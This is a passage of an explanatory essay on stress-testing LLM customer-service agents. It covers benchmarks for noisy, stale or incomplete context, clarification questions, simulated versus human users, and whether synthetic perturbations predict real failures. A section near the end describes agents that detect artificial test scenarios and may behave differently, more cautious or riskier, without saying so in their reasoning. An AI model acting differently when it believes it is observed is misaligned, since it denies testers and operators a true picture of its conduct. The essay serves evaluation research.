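| Gemini 2.5 Pro, airline | 52.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 44.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, retail | 67.8% | 56.9% | 32.2% | 25.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, airline | 49.2% | 40.2% | 32.0% | 34.0% |

The most quoted figure from this work, a drop of up to 80%, comes from a small model with 8 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues averaged its 11 scores with a harmonic mean, which one very low score can drag down, and the model's retail score fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. With an ordinary average, its overall loss would be about 45%.

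Lee and colleagues filtered out distractors that made a task easier. Filtering out distractors that change the answer is just as important. *MINTEval* (2026) inserted one, three or five distracting sentences between the facts of simple stories, and removed any sentence with the same subject and object as a fact in the story. Scores still generally fell as the number of distracting sentences grew. For an airline, the equivalent precaution would be to remove old chats containing any customer request that might still be open, because an agent that acts on an unanswered request for a seat change hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

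Extra text also makes the context longer, and *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) cites evidence that length alone can lower performance. Long tasks also involve more steps. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) separates the effects of length and steps by giving agents the same operations over the same number of turns, once with the full history and once with a shortened one. A tester who blames a failure on old luggage complaints should similarly try replacing them with neutral text of the same length.

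Length can't be the whole explanation, though. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) found that a single unrelated sentence, such as "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently", weakened a model's internal support for the right answer, mainly because the question itself contributed less to that support. Weaker support doesn't always produce a wrong answer, but it is a reason to expect some harm from even short irrelevant text.

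### A few words of policy

In τ-bench's airline policy, a single clause can change which action is correct. The policy allows a full refund on insured bookings if the customer cancels for health or weather reasons, but the answer key for one task requires refunds for other reasons too. Another clause offers compensation to certain customers who complain about a delay *and* want to change or cancel their flight. The answer key requires compensation even if they want to do neither.

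*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) keeps these mismatches and treats the answer key as what the airline really wants and the written policy as a faulty description of it, so an agent has to learn the real rule from feedback. This is a reasonable test of learning, but without that feedback, an agent that follows the written policy exactly will fail. As with the outdated refund policy, the agent needs some way to discover which rule applies.

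Sometimes the policy doesn't determine the correct action. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that seven of the 50 airline tasks had no uniquely correct action. The next version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, revised all seven, but only by editing customers' instructions or the expected actions. As a result, two tasks that depend on the same clause now have opposite answers, with a workaround allowed in the first and refused in the second. According to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), the expected solution to the first task is to upgrade a basic-economy booking and then change its flights, although the policy forbids changing flights while the booking is basic economy. If a tester reworded that clause, nobody could tell whether a changed result came from the new wording or from the existing ambiguity.

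A change that alters the right action can still make a good test if the tester writes a new answer key. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) recommends that experts make small edits that change the correct label, and describes this as almost the opposite of an adversarial example. In the airline case, the tester would run the cancellation under both the old and the new refund policy and give credit only if the agent gets both right. An agent that refuses every refund would then get no credit, although it would pass half of an ordinary test.

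Outdated context is a common source of such changes, because the old and new versions of a fact look alike. *StaleBench* (2026) found that searches of an agent's memory returned the outdated version of a fact 53% of the time. Two search methods returned the same statement first on all 468 queries and differed only in what else they returned. But when the model reading the results couldn't see dates, its accuracy differed by 65.6 percentage points between the two methods. If the real system shows dates, a test that hides them will exaggerate the problem.

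New information can also cancel an old fact without mentioning it. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a user who cycles to work every day and months later asks how to recover from a broken leg. An assistant that then plans the user's commute for the week shouldn't suggest cycling. They wrote 400 such conflicts, hid them in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and asked about each in three ways: directly, with a question that assumed the old fact, and with an ordinary request that depended on the new one. The best model answered 55.2% correctly.

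### When the agent should ask

When a task lacks information, the agent's best first step may be to ask a question. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests which omissions matter by deleting details from complete tasks, running agents several times on each shortened version, and sorting the versions by outcome.

| Label | What the agents did | Versions of office tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Never succeeded | 146 |
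| Divergent | Succeeded sometimes, with varying final results | 54 |
| Benign | Always succeeded | 15 |
| New task | Never succeeded, but always reached the same result | 18 |

The last label applies to deletions that leave a complete but different request. For example, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users", which needs no clarification but has a different answer. A language model checked whether the agents had done what the shortened request asked. Pu and colleagues then discarded these 18 versions.

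This method can't detect a bad assumption that every agent shares. If the airline customer's refund condition is missing and every agent cancels without asking about it, the method would label the omission benign.

Asking questions helped a lot in some of these tests. On one set of 100 shortened tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% in at least one of three attempts, and 78% when it could question a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs on that set. Twenty of the tasks were benign, meaning that agents could do without an answer, so GPT-5.2 must have asked in at least 85% of its runs on those. A test made up only of tasks with missing information would reward asking almost every time, so it should also include complete tasks and count unnecessary questions.

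The instructions matter as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when Pu and colleagues told it that the user was a supervisor waiting to answer, but only 124 when they described the user as a busy executive. The benefit from asking also fell, from 25.6 to 16.7 points of partial credit. An airline that tells its agent not to bother customers should expect similar declines.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a request can leave out or make ambiguous: the goal, the context needed to reach it, and restrictions on how to do so. It tested five models on 48 tasks in four harnesses, the software that manages a model's context and tool calls. Each task had seven versions, with three attempts at each, for a total of 20,160 runs. No one answered the agents' questions.

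| Version of the task | Finished | Finished without breaking a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Restrictions ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 0.0% |

The zero in the last row comes from grading agents against rules they hadn't been given. Some of those failures may be fair, since an agent arguably shouldn't open a file of credentials even if no rule forbids it. But the original answer key is no longer valid when the missing rule is one that a sensible employee couldn't guess. For example, an airline might bar its agent from opening loyalty accounts during a cancellation. If the tester deletes that rule and still fails every agent that opens one, the score reflects the deletion and not the agent's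 judgement.

Huang and colleagues also estimated what answers to the agents' questions would have achieved. Their formula keeps a run's own result $J$ if the agent didn't ask ($C = 0$). If it did ask ($C = 1$), the formula replaces the result with $F$, the same system's average success on the complete task:

$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1-C)J + CF$$

Under the optimistic assumption that every question would have brought back all the missing information, estimated success rises from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, but only from 0.0% to 3.2% when the restrictions are missing. The smaller increase implies that agents asked in roughly 4% of the runs with missing restrictions. As expected, they asked less often than when the goal was vague, because a missing prohibition looks like permission.

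### Instructions spread over several turns

A customer may also give the agent everything it needs, but gradually. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them over several turns. Average performance fell from 90% to 65%. Models proposed solutions too early, guessed at details they had not yet been given, and relied too heavily on their own earlier wrong answers.

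In the original design, a language model plays the user and rewords the pieces. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) removes that source of variation by sending the pieces word for word in a fixed order, one per turn. It uses 535 tasks from the same collection, each split into 3 to 12 pieces. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reproduces the effect, with drops of at least 31%, and then trains models to recover 75% to 100% of the gap.

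*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that these users don't correct a model's wrong assumptions. A real customer who reads "I've found your Bergen booking" would normally object if the trip was to Oslo, so the measured drop may be larger than an airline would see.

Splitting a request across several messages can change the task when an agent takes actions. "Cancel my booking, but only if I get my money back" means that the agent should leave a non-refundable booking alone. If the customer sends "Cancel my booking" and adds the condition a minute later, an agent that has already cancelled did what the customer had asked up to that point. A model answering a mathematics question can revise its answer when the next piece arrives, but the airline agent may not be able to restore the seat. The tester needs to decide whether the agent should act,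 ask for confirmation, or wait after the first message, and the airline's policy should make this clear.

### Twelve ways to change one task

Xu and colleagues made the broadest attempt to apply such changes systematically. Their benchmark, *AgentPerturb*, combines four channels with three types of change. Their examples come from a coding task, but the same scheme would give an airline tester something like this:

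| Channel | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | Which booking to cancel | A long story about the holiday | A misspelled destination |
| Procedures and policies | The step that checks the fare rules | An old procedure beside the current one | "Refund first, then check the fare" |
| Carried-over context | The customer's earlier choice between two bookings | A finished chat about luggage | A note giving the booking the wrong fare type |
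| Tool descriptions | An argument the tool needs | Two names for the same tool | A cancellation tool under a name that doesn't work |

The pipeline has four steps:

1. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model, reads the clean task and chooses one channel and one type of change that would suit it.
2. A language model writes the edit, guided by examples for that channel and type.
3. If the edit removes something the agent needs, the grading changes to require a question.
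4. Another language model checks that the task is still valid and solvable, that only one channel changed, and that the task still runs. If an edit fails any check, the pipeline rejects it and generates a new one.

Xu and colleagues applied all 12 combinations to 25 office tasks from APEX-Agents, which cover banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 tasks from Toolathlon, which uses ordinary software applications. This gave each of ten models 300 perturbed runs per benchmark. Losses varied widely around the averages of 21.8% and 26.4% reported earlier. On the office tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 84.0 to 80.3, while the closely related DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 88.0 to 47.0. Kimi-K3 lost 2.5% of its score on the office tasks but 28.1% on the software tasks.

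The two benchmarks also exposed different weaknesses in the five models that had detailed results on both. On the office tasks, changes to procedures and redundant information did the most harm, and several combinations were about equally damaging. On the software tasks, removing information from the user's message was far more damaging than any other combination.

That combination often tests whether an agent asks for help, and the result may depend on the harness. Xu and colleagues ran every model in Codex CLI. *AM-Bench* tested four harnesses on incomplete tasks, and agents asked for help in 26.6% of runs in one harness but in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three, including Codex. A different harness might therefore have changed the main finding on the software tasks. It would be clearer to report how often the agent asked, and how well it did once it had an answer, separately from the results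 for the other two types of change.

Requiring the agent to ask for missing information can also be too strict. In one office task, the edit deleted a company's trading multiple of 17.1 from notes of an earlier conversation. The agent needed this number to calculate (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or 5,871.6 million dollars, but instead reported 4.5 × 466, or 2,097.0 million. The multiple still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could open. The paper describes asking for the number as a requirement, but an agent that found it in the deck would have no reason to ask.

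Xu and colleagues use one model to write the edits and another to approve them, which is cheap, but they don't report how often people would agree with the approvals. Suppose 30% of the edits are invalid before checking, and the checker accepts all the valid edits and one in ten of the invalid ones. About 4% of the accepted tasks would then be invalid. If agents failed all the invalid tasks, those tasks would account for nearly 3 points of the 15.3-point average drop on the office tasks.

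One of the paper's examples suggests that this is a real risk. The paper changes the branch named in a coding request from "main" to "release" and classifies this as incorrect information in the user's message. Unless something else in the task reveals the mistake, an agent that uses the release branch has done what the user asked. Failing it would be like replacing the airline customer's Oslo booking with a Bergen booking and then failing the agent for cancelling the Bergen one.

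Some of the context is artificial even before the edit. The office tasks have no earlier conversation, so a model wrote one and then damaged it. The software tasks are the 25 of 79 for which all the runs finished within the computing budget, so they aren't a random sample.

### What the failed runs looked like

Xu and colleagues also read all 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on the clean task and failed on the perturbed one. In 27, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. In two it expressed a passing doubt, and in one it identified a problem but gave up. It never suspected that an instruction or source had been altered. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and carry it through to the answer.

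Because each model tried each version only once, a failure could be bad luck. The software results suggest that most weren't. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved seven clean tasks, which had 84 perturbed versions. Subtracting the 20 audited failures leaves 64 successes, which account for almost all of its reported 21.4% success rate over 300 runs. It therefore solved almost no perturbed versions of the tasks it had failed when clean, though chance should have produced some successes on those too.

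The audit explains much less about the office tasks. It covers ten failures, but the model's 41-point drop over 300 runs equals the credit for about 123 completed tasks. Most of that loss must come from runs outside the audit, perhaps ones that earned partial credit.

The damage also didn't grow with the size of the edit. For another model, Hunyuan-3-High, a false tool description lowered success by 21.1 percentage points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3. There were only 19 cases of each, so the gap is about three tasks. Still, a difference is plausible, because a missing tool is obvious, while a wrong description causes no error message.

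### Solvable, but not reasonably

Since neither length nor similarity can bound a change of context, solvability may look like a good substitute, because it excludes impossible tasks. In symbols, some strategy $\pi$ must have a chance of succeeding at the perturbed task $p(t)$:

$$\max_{\pi}\, s_{\pi}(p(t)) > 0$$

But requiring that the task stay solvable doesn't limit how hard it can be. Suppose a tester leaves last year's refund policy in the airline agent's instructions, marked as current, and puts this year's policy in an attachment to one of 600 archived staff emails, which a tool opens one at a time. The task is solvable because an agent that opens all 600 will find the right policy. No reasonable employee would read through them all before answering a customer about a refund, and the airline wouldn't want them to. If 600 emails aren't enough to make an agent fail, the tester can use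 60,000. Any agent's worst-case score over every solvable perturbation would therefore be close to zero, and the airline would learn nothing from it.

Solvability is also hard to measure from results. *ToolRobustBench* tested 144 tasks in which a tool's reply had lost some of its evidence. At least one model solved 34.0% of them, which proves that those were solvable. A person examined 60 of the tasks and found that the answer was at least partly recoverable from the damaged reply in 68.3%. Keeping only tasks that a model has solved would thus discard many fair ones, while keeping every task would include some that may be impossible.

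A tester can also limit the effort a change adds by comparing the shortest correct solutions before and after it. Without the change, the agent needs three calls to look up the booking, check the fare rules and cancel. If the limit is twice the original number, the changed task can require at most six calls. A timeout that requires a status check and a second cancellation attempt brings the total to five, so that case stays in the test. The case with 600 emails is excluded because it exceeds the limit.

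This wouldn't catch every unreasonable task, because some are difficult without needing any extra steps. In one example from Chao and colleagues, a user who had settled in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by relentless dry heat. The assistant should conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland. This takes no tool call, since the clue is in the text, but many people don't know where bark scorpions live, and those who do might assume that the user was on holiday. A tester can find such cases by giving a sample of the perturbed tasks to people who do the job, with the same information and tools as the agent. If most of them also miss the expected answer on a task, failing it isn't evidence that the agent is fragile.

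## How can anyone check that a perturbation is realistic?

People who do the job can tell a tester whether a perturbed task is fair and whether it looks familiar. For example, airline staff might remember a refund that went through after a timeout. That would show the fault is possible, but a tester usually wants to know how closely the whole test resembles the airline's ordinary work. Testers can check realism in four ways, each stricter than the last.

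| Test | Question | Evidence needed | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Has anyone documented this happening? | A bug report, an incident report or a published study | Almost anyone |
| Frequency | Does it occur in the test about as often as in use? | Counts from logs, including the cases where nothing went wrong | The operator |
| Indistinguishability | Can people tell it from real traffic? | Real and artificial examples, and judges who don't know which is which | The operator, or researchers who recruit users |
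| Prediction | Do scores under it forecast failures in service? | Test scores and failure records for the same agents | An operator that audits its agents' work |

The tests are only roughly in order of difficulty, because a perturbation can fail one test and pass a harder one. For example, synthetic snow looks fake to people, but it predicts fairly well how image models will perform on real snow.

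### Faults that would never reach a customer

*AgentRobustBench* meets the provenance test by linking each type of perturbation to a bug report or a study. This isn't enough, because programmers make some mistakes that they fix before release. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (2012) describes more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems, in which engineers injected small programming mistakes into one part of a system to see how the rest was affected. Up to 72% of the injected faults were unlike those that remain in released software, because the developers' regression tests (checks rerun after each change) consistently caught them.

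The share depends on the system and on what counts as representative. In *Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software*, Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues (2010) used the same technique to inject over 40,000 faults into a database system and concluded that 15% would not realistically have escaped testing.

Someone testing an agent can apply the same filter. If the cancellation tool rejected every request, the airline would notice in its first trial, so testing with this fault reveals little about how the agent would perform in an ordinary week. A tool that fails only when a booking combines a voucher with two passengers could go unnoticed for months. The tester can run each injected fault through the airline's pre-launch checks and set aside those that the checks catch. This filter doesn't work for outside services, which can change or fail after the launch.

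Frequency is harder to establish because it requires logs. *AgentNoiseBench* drew its kinds of noise from real conversations, but a language model wrote the wording, so the counts are evidence for the categories but not for the individual sentences. Counting each category separately also misses combinations. A customer rushing to catch a train may misspell the destination, leave out the booking number and lose patience at the first question. A test that introduces one problem at a time never includes this combination, even if each problem occurs at the right rate.

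### Typing errors, real and artificial

To test whether perturbed requests are distinguishable from real ones, a tester can mix equal numbers of both and ask judges to sort them. A judge who can't tell them apart will be right about half the time, and with 200 requests will usually score between 43% and 57%. A score of 70% therefore means that the perturbed requests differ from the real ones in some way the judge can detect.

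Automatic filters take less work but can reject realistic perturbations. Chataigner and colleagues detected unnatural paraphrases by comparing their perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, with that of the original sentence. This can catch clumsy rewrites of well-formed sentences. But "cancle my bergen flght pls" is also hard to predict, even though it is a normal message from someone typing on a phone. A tester who applied the same filter to customer requests might remove the most realistic ones.

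Language models aren't ideal sources of typing errors either. When Zhou and colleagues built *AgentRobustBench*, they found that stronger models tended to correct errors silently or refuse to add them, so they used GPT-4o-mini, which was more willing to write messy text. They describe the result as single-character keyboard noise. People also misspell words by sound, and phones replace misspelled words with real ones. An agent can easily recognise "flght" as a mistake, but "fair" for "fare" passes a spelling check, and a phone that changes one city's name to another's leaves no sign of an error.

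Some evidence suggests that the difference matters. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, cite work by Belinkov and Bisk on synthetic and natural one-word substitutions in text, which found that robustness to one kind carried over to the other only to a limited extent. An airline could check its own case by measuring how many of its customers' messages contain an error, how many errors each has, and how often the wrong word is a real word. It could then compare these figures with those for the artificial messages.

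### Simulated customers and real ones

Much of the "human" variation in agent tests comes from language models that play the customer. Two groups have replaced these simulated users with people while keeping the agent and tasks the same.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customer in all 165 airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. Three groups each covered the full set, which showed how much people differ. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The team compared these conversations with those of 31 user simulators.

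The simulators were wordier and more polite than people, and gave more information at once. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. 49.0% of its turns were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. A typical simulated customer opened with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. People were more likely to begin with something like "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". They also complained more openly when the agent refused something, while simulators tended to change the subject politely.

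To measure the resemblance, the team scored each feature of behaviour by comparing the simulator's rate $M$ with the human rate $H$:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

A perfect match scores 100. GPT-4o scores about 7 for short turns and about 48 for polite turns. The team combined scores like these with two others, one for how well each simulator reproduced the agent's success rate with people and one for how closely its ratings of the agent matched people's ratings. The best simulator reached 76.0 out of 100 on the combined index, while groups of people compared with one another averaged 92.7. Because the formula compares averages, a simulator that lacks variety can still score well. If every simulated customer were mildly polite, the average could match that of a group in which some people are charming and others rude.

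These differences affected the agent's score. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but it scored higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. A lower score doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic, because an agent can also fail when the simulated customer is confused about what to ask for. With four models specially trained to imitate users or people, the agent succeeded less often than it did with people, which the team attributes to the models' difficulty in following the role-play instructions.

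It's also hard to fix a simulator by describing real people to it. The team wrote a persona for GPT-5-mini based on what they had learned and tried it on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to human behaviour, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, asked whether simulators are less accurate for some tasks and customers than for others. They ran GPT-4o as both agent and user five times on each retail task, then picked three tasks at each success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%), for a total of 18. Each participant, from the United States, India, Kenya or Nigeria, played the customer in four of these tasks.

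The average success rate hid large errors because those in opposite directions largely cancelled out. Over the 18 tasks, the average was 50% in simulation, by design, and 45.2% with American participants. But tasks that never succeeded in simulation succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and tasks that succeeded 60% of the time in simulation succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. The typical error at a given level of difficulty was 15.1 percentage points.

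Some of the error on the hardest tasks may come from how the team selected them. An agent that succeeds at a task 30% of the time will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time, so some tasks look impossible only because of bad luck. New simulated runs would show how much this matters. Selection can't explain the error on the tasks with a 60% success rate, because the average over all retail tasks was about 68%, so luck would more likely have made those tasks look too hard than too easy.

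The agent's success rate also varied between groups of customers. It was 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 participants. Success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria didn't differ significantly from those of the American groups of the same age. The simulator was also a worse substitute for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with a typical error of 20.3 points instead of 11.7. Chataigner and colleagues had already included this dialect in their paraphrases, and these results suggest that it belongs in a test of a customer service agent.

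The choice of simulator also affects the agent's success rate. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks, the success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. That 9-point difference is about as large as the 8.8-point drop from rewording requests in *ReliabilityBench*. A developer who changes the simulator between two versions of a test could easily mistake the simulator's effect for a change in the agent's robustness.

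The participants in both studies played customers, mostly for pay, after reading a description of what to ask for. If a participant overlooks one of three requests, the final database is wrong and the agent is scored as failing. A real customer is unlikely to forget why they wrote, so the human scores could underestimate how often agents succeed in service. They are still better evidence than the simulated scores about how people write and react.

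### What image classifiers showed about prediction

Researchers have tested directly whether synthetic corruptions of photographs, such as blur, noise and artificial fog, predict how a model will handle new, unedited photographs. The corruptions are easy to add, so if they do predict this, there is less need to collect and label new photographs.

Taori and colleagues tested this with 204 models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, under 213 conditions. They separated synthetic changes, which edit an existing image, from natural ones, which use unedited images from a different source. One of the natural tests was ImageNetV2, built by repeating the process that produced the original test images. People recognise objects in the two sets about equally well, but every ordinary model did worse on ImageNetV2.

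A simple comparison of scores would be misleading, because accurate models tend to do better on everything. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve $\beta$ to the ordinary models, which gives the accuracy to expect on the new images from a model's accuracy on the original ones. They called the difference between a model's actual and expected accuracy its effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

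Suppose model A scores 80% on the original images and 75% on the new ones, and model B scores 90% and 76%. If ordinary models that score 80% on the original images score 70% on the new ones, and those that score 90% fall to 80%, then A does 5 points better than expected and B does 4 points worse, although B scores higher on both sets.

No single synthetic measure consistently predicted natural robustness. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to synthetic corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and for norm-bounded attacks the correlation was −0.05.

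Resistance to the attacks did predict resistance to similar changes. Models trained to resist small pixel changes were also more consistent across neighbouring video frames, which differ only slightly. On two video tests, their accuracy was on average 6.7 and 4.9 points higher than expected. But this training also lowered their overall accuracy, so models of one common design were still less accurate on the same frames than their ordinarily trained versions.

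*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) later reported much stronger correlations, comparing 21 models on five natural test sets. Robustness to the standard set of corruptions correlated with natural robustness at 0.70 on average, and at 0.86 for ImageNetV2. Part of the large difference from 0.24 probably comes from the measure, because Laugros and colleagues used the plain loss of accuracy without subtracting what a model's clean accuracy would predict. They considered their models comparable in clean accuracy, but the models ranged from the small ResNet-18 to the much larger ResNeXt-101.

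They also found that more varied sets of corruptions were more predictive. They sorted 40 corruptions into six categories according to whether training on one helped with another. Sets of six corruptions from two categories had an average correlation of 0.67 with the natural tests, compared with 0.72 for sets of six that covered all the categories. Sets with three corruptions from each category reached 0.75. These gains are modest, but they suggest that a tester who can use only six perturbations should not choose only typing errors.

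Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied models that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared scores on artificially altered images with scores on photographs taken in real bad weather and at night. The overall correlation was 0.76, and they concluded that synthetic corruptions are a reliable substitute. Their results for individual conditions are much less uniform:

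| Synthetic change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog about twice as well as artificial fog did. A perturbation's name, or even its resemblance to the real thing, is therefore a poor guide to what it predicts. The scores are raw, so the overall figure may partly reflect better models doing better in all conditions. More recently, *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) found that three training methods ranked differently under synthetic corruptions than under natural changes, though two of the methods had only one training run each.

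### Mutants and real software faults

Software engineers have asked the same question about mutants, which are copies of a program with one small artificial fault, such as "less than" changed to "less than or equal to". Researchers use mutants to compare test suites, assuming that a suite that catches more mutants also catches more real faults.

For *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. They also generated 230,000 mutants, which are copies of a program with one small edit. For each real fault, they took a test suite that missed it and added the test that exposes it. If the enlarged suite also caught at least one more mutant, they counted the fault as coupled to mutants. This was true of 73% of the faults. For 63 faults, no obvious kind of mutation would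 have produced a coupled mutant. More than half of those came from a wrong or incomplete algorithm, which a single small edit can't imitate.

Just and colleagues also found that suites that caught more mutants tended to catch more real faults, but they didn't account for the number of tests in each suite, and a bigger suite catches more of both. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) repeated the comparison on Java and C programs in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* Most correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75 when suite size varied, and fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20 when size was held constant. Suite size had the same effect on these correlations as clean accuracy had for image models.

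Mutants were still useful for improving a suite. Among suites of equal size, the 10% that caught the most mutants were better at catching real faults than randomly chosen suites. For faults where the difference was statistically significant, the average improvement was 11% in the Java programs and 46% in the C programs. A perturbation can similarly help a developer find and fix weaknesses in an agent even if the score is a poor forecast.

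Agents probably have an equivalent of the wrong algorithm. A typing error or a timeout is a small local change, but problems in real use might come from two departments applying different refund policies, or from a merger that leaves half the bookings in another system. A tester who starts from a clean task and makes one edit is unlikely to create either situation.

### What a prediction test for agents would involve

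The bug reports behind *AgentRobustBench* and the logs behind *AgentNoiseBench* are evidence of where perturbations come from and how often they occur. To show that scores under perturbation predict failures in deployment, someone would have to compare the two across agents, controlling for the agents' scores on unperturbed tasks.

Few operators have enough agents to do this the way Taori and colleagues did. If an airline has deployed five versions of its agent, even a correlation of 0.8 between test scores and failures could easily be chance. With five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Developers have many more versions, but most of them never serve a customer.

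A single agent can still provide a useful check. Suppose it recovers from 60% of injected timeouts. The airline can take 200 conversations in which a real timeout occurred and count how many ended correctly. If the agent recovered in only 35% of them, real timeouts are harder in some way that the injected ones don't reproduce. They may last longer or affect several tools. Repeating this comparison for each type of fault would show which perturbations to trust. It wouldn't work for silent errors unless the airline also audits conversations in which nothing seemed to go wrong.

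The airline also has to decide what counts as a failure. Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked their participants whether the agent had succeeded and compared the answers with the benchmark's automatic grades. Among conversations with a failing grade, participants judged 70.6% to be successes. Among those with a passing grade, they judged 33% to be failures or only partial successes. Some of this disagreement arises because the grader accepts only one final state of the database. But customers can't see the database either, and someone who receives an undeserved refund is unlikely to complain. A score under perturbation could therefore be a good predictor of accounting errors but a poor predictor of complaints.

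### When the agent can tell that it is a test

A language model can detect signs that a scenario is artificial and may behave differently as a result. This problem hardly arises for an image classifier, which only labels the picture it is given. In one example from Zhou, Sun and colleagues, a simulated customer named Sarah Johnson gives an email address at example.com, a domain reserved for documentation. A person might not notice this, but a model has read thousands of software manuals with similar addresses. Other clues could include a database with only a dozen customers, or a tool that fails with the same tidy error message every time.

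A model's training data may also include the test itself. Seshadri and colleagues chose GPT-4o as their agent partly because its May 2024 version came out a month before τ-bench. Sonnet 4.5 is newer, so they couldn't tell whether the higher success rate with it as the customer came from its greater ability or from training on the benchmark.

This could bias a score in either direction. An agent that treats a conversation as an exam might check the customer's identity more carefully than it would with a real customer, or it might take more risks because no real money seems to be involved. If the clean task in a stress test looks natural and the perturbed one looks staged, the difference between the two scores reflects both the perturbation and the agent's reaction to being tested.

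A tester can run the same perturbation twice, once with obviously artificial details and once with plausible ones. In an airline test, the plausible version would have ordinary names, a full-sized database and error messages copied from the real booking system. If the agent's behaviour changes, the artificial details are affecting it. If it doesn't, both versions could still contain other clues that they are tests.

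Testers can also ask a model to sort a mixture of test and service transcripts, as they would ask human judges to do. Human judges alone aren't enough because a model may use clues that people overlook. However, a model that can sort transcripts when asked may not do so during a task such as handling a refund. It may also respond to the clues without mentioning a test in its written reasoning.

### Building tests from production traffic

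The most direct way to make a test resemble real traffic is to build it from real traffic. An airline could sample past conversations, remove personal details, restore the database to its earlier state, and have an employee work out the correct outcome of each case. This would help with frequency and indistinguishability, but every step has drawbacks.

Privacy is the first obstacle, as it was for Chataigner and colleagues. Deleting names doesn't always protect customers, since an unusual route on a particular date may identify a passenger. Replacing those details with invented ones protects the passenger but can make the test look artificial again. The airline can do some of this work internally, but outside researchers then have to trust its description of data they can't inspect.

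A tester also can't simply replay recorded conversations, because the customer in the log answered the old agent's questions and a new agent may ask different ones. But the customer wrote the first message before the agent said anything, so a tester can use real opening messages word for word and simulate only the later turns. The logs still leave out people who saw a chat window and phoned instead.

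An operator that can't publish its messages could publish statistics about them, such as the share of requests with no booking number, the distribution of message lengths, and how often customers correct themselves. Outside testers could then adjust their perturbations to match. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour for simulated users, in which testers compare agents broadly with simulators, then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, and report whether the ranking of the agents stays the same. They also recommend using one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and another to evaluate it, because otherwise the simulator may resemble people only on the conversations used to tune it.

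## Should the test look for typical trouble or for the worst case?

A test built from an airline's own traffic can estimate how often its agent fails in an ordinary week. That average can be low even when a few situations cause most of the failures. Suppose a task has 1,000 equally common variations, and the agent fails 1% of the time on 950 of them, 20% on another 49, and every time on the last one. Its average failure rate is 2.03%.

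The probability that the agent fails at task $t$ after perturbation $p$ is $f(p) = 1 - s(p(t))$. A tester can measure the mean of $f$ over a distribution $D$, its maximum over a set $S$, or an intermediate statistic that describes the tail, the perturbations that do the most harm. One tail measure is the share of perturbations whose failure probability exceeds some threshold. Another is the quantile $Q(n)$, the failure probability that only one in $n$ perturbations reaches.

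| Measure | Formula | Now | After fixing the variation that always fails | After halving the errors on the 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{p \sim D}[f(p)]$ | 2.03% | 1.93% | 1.56% |
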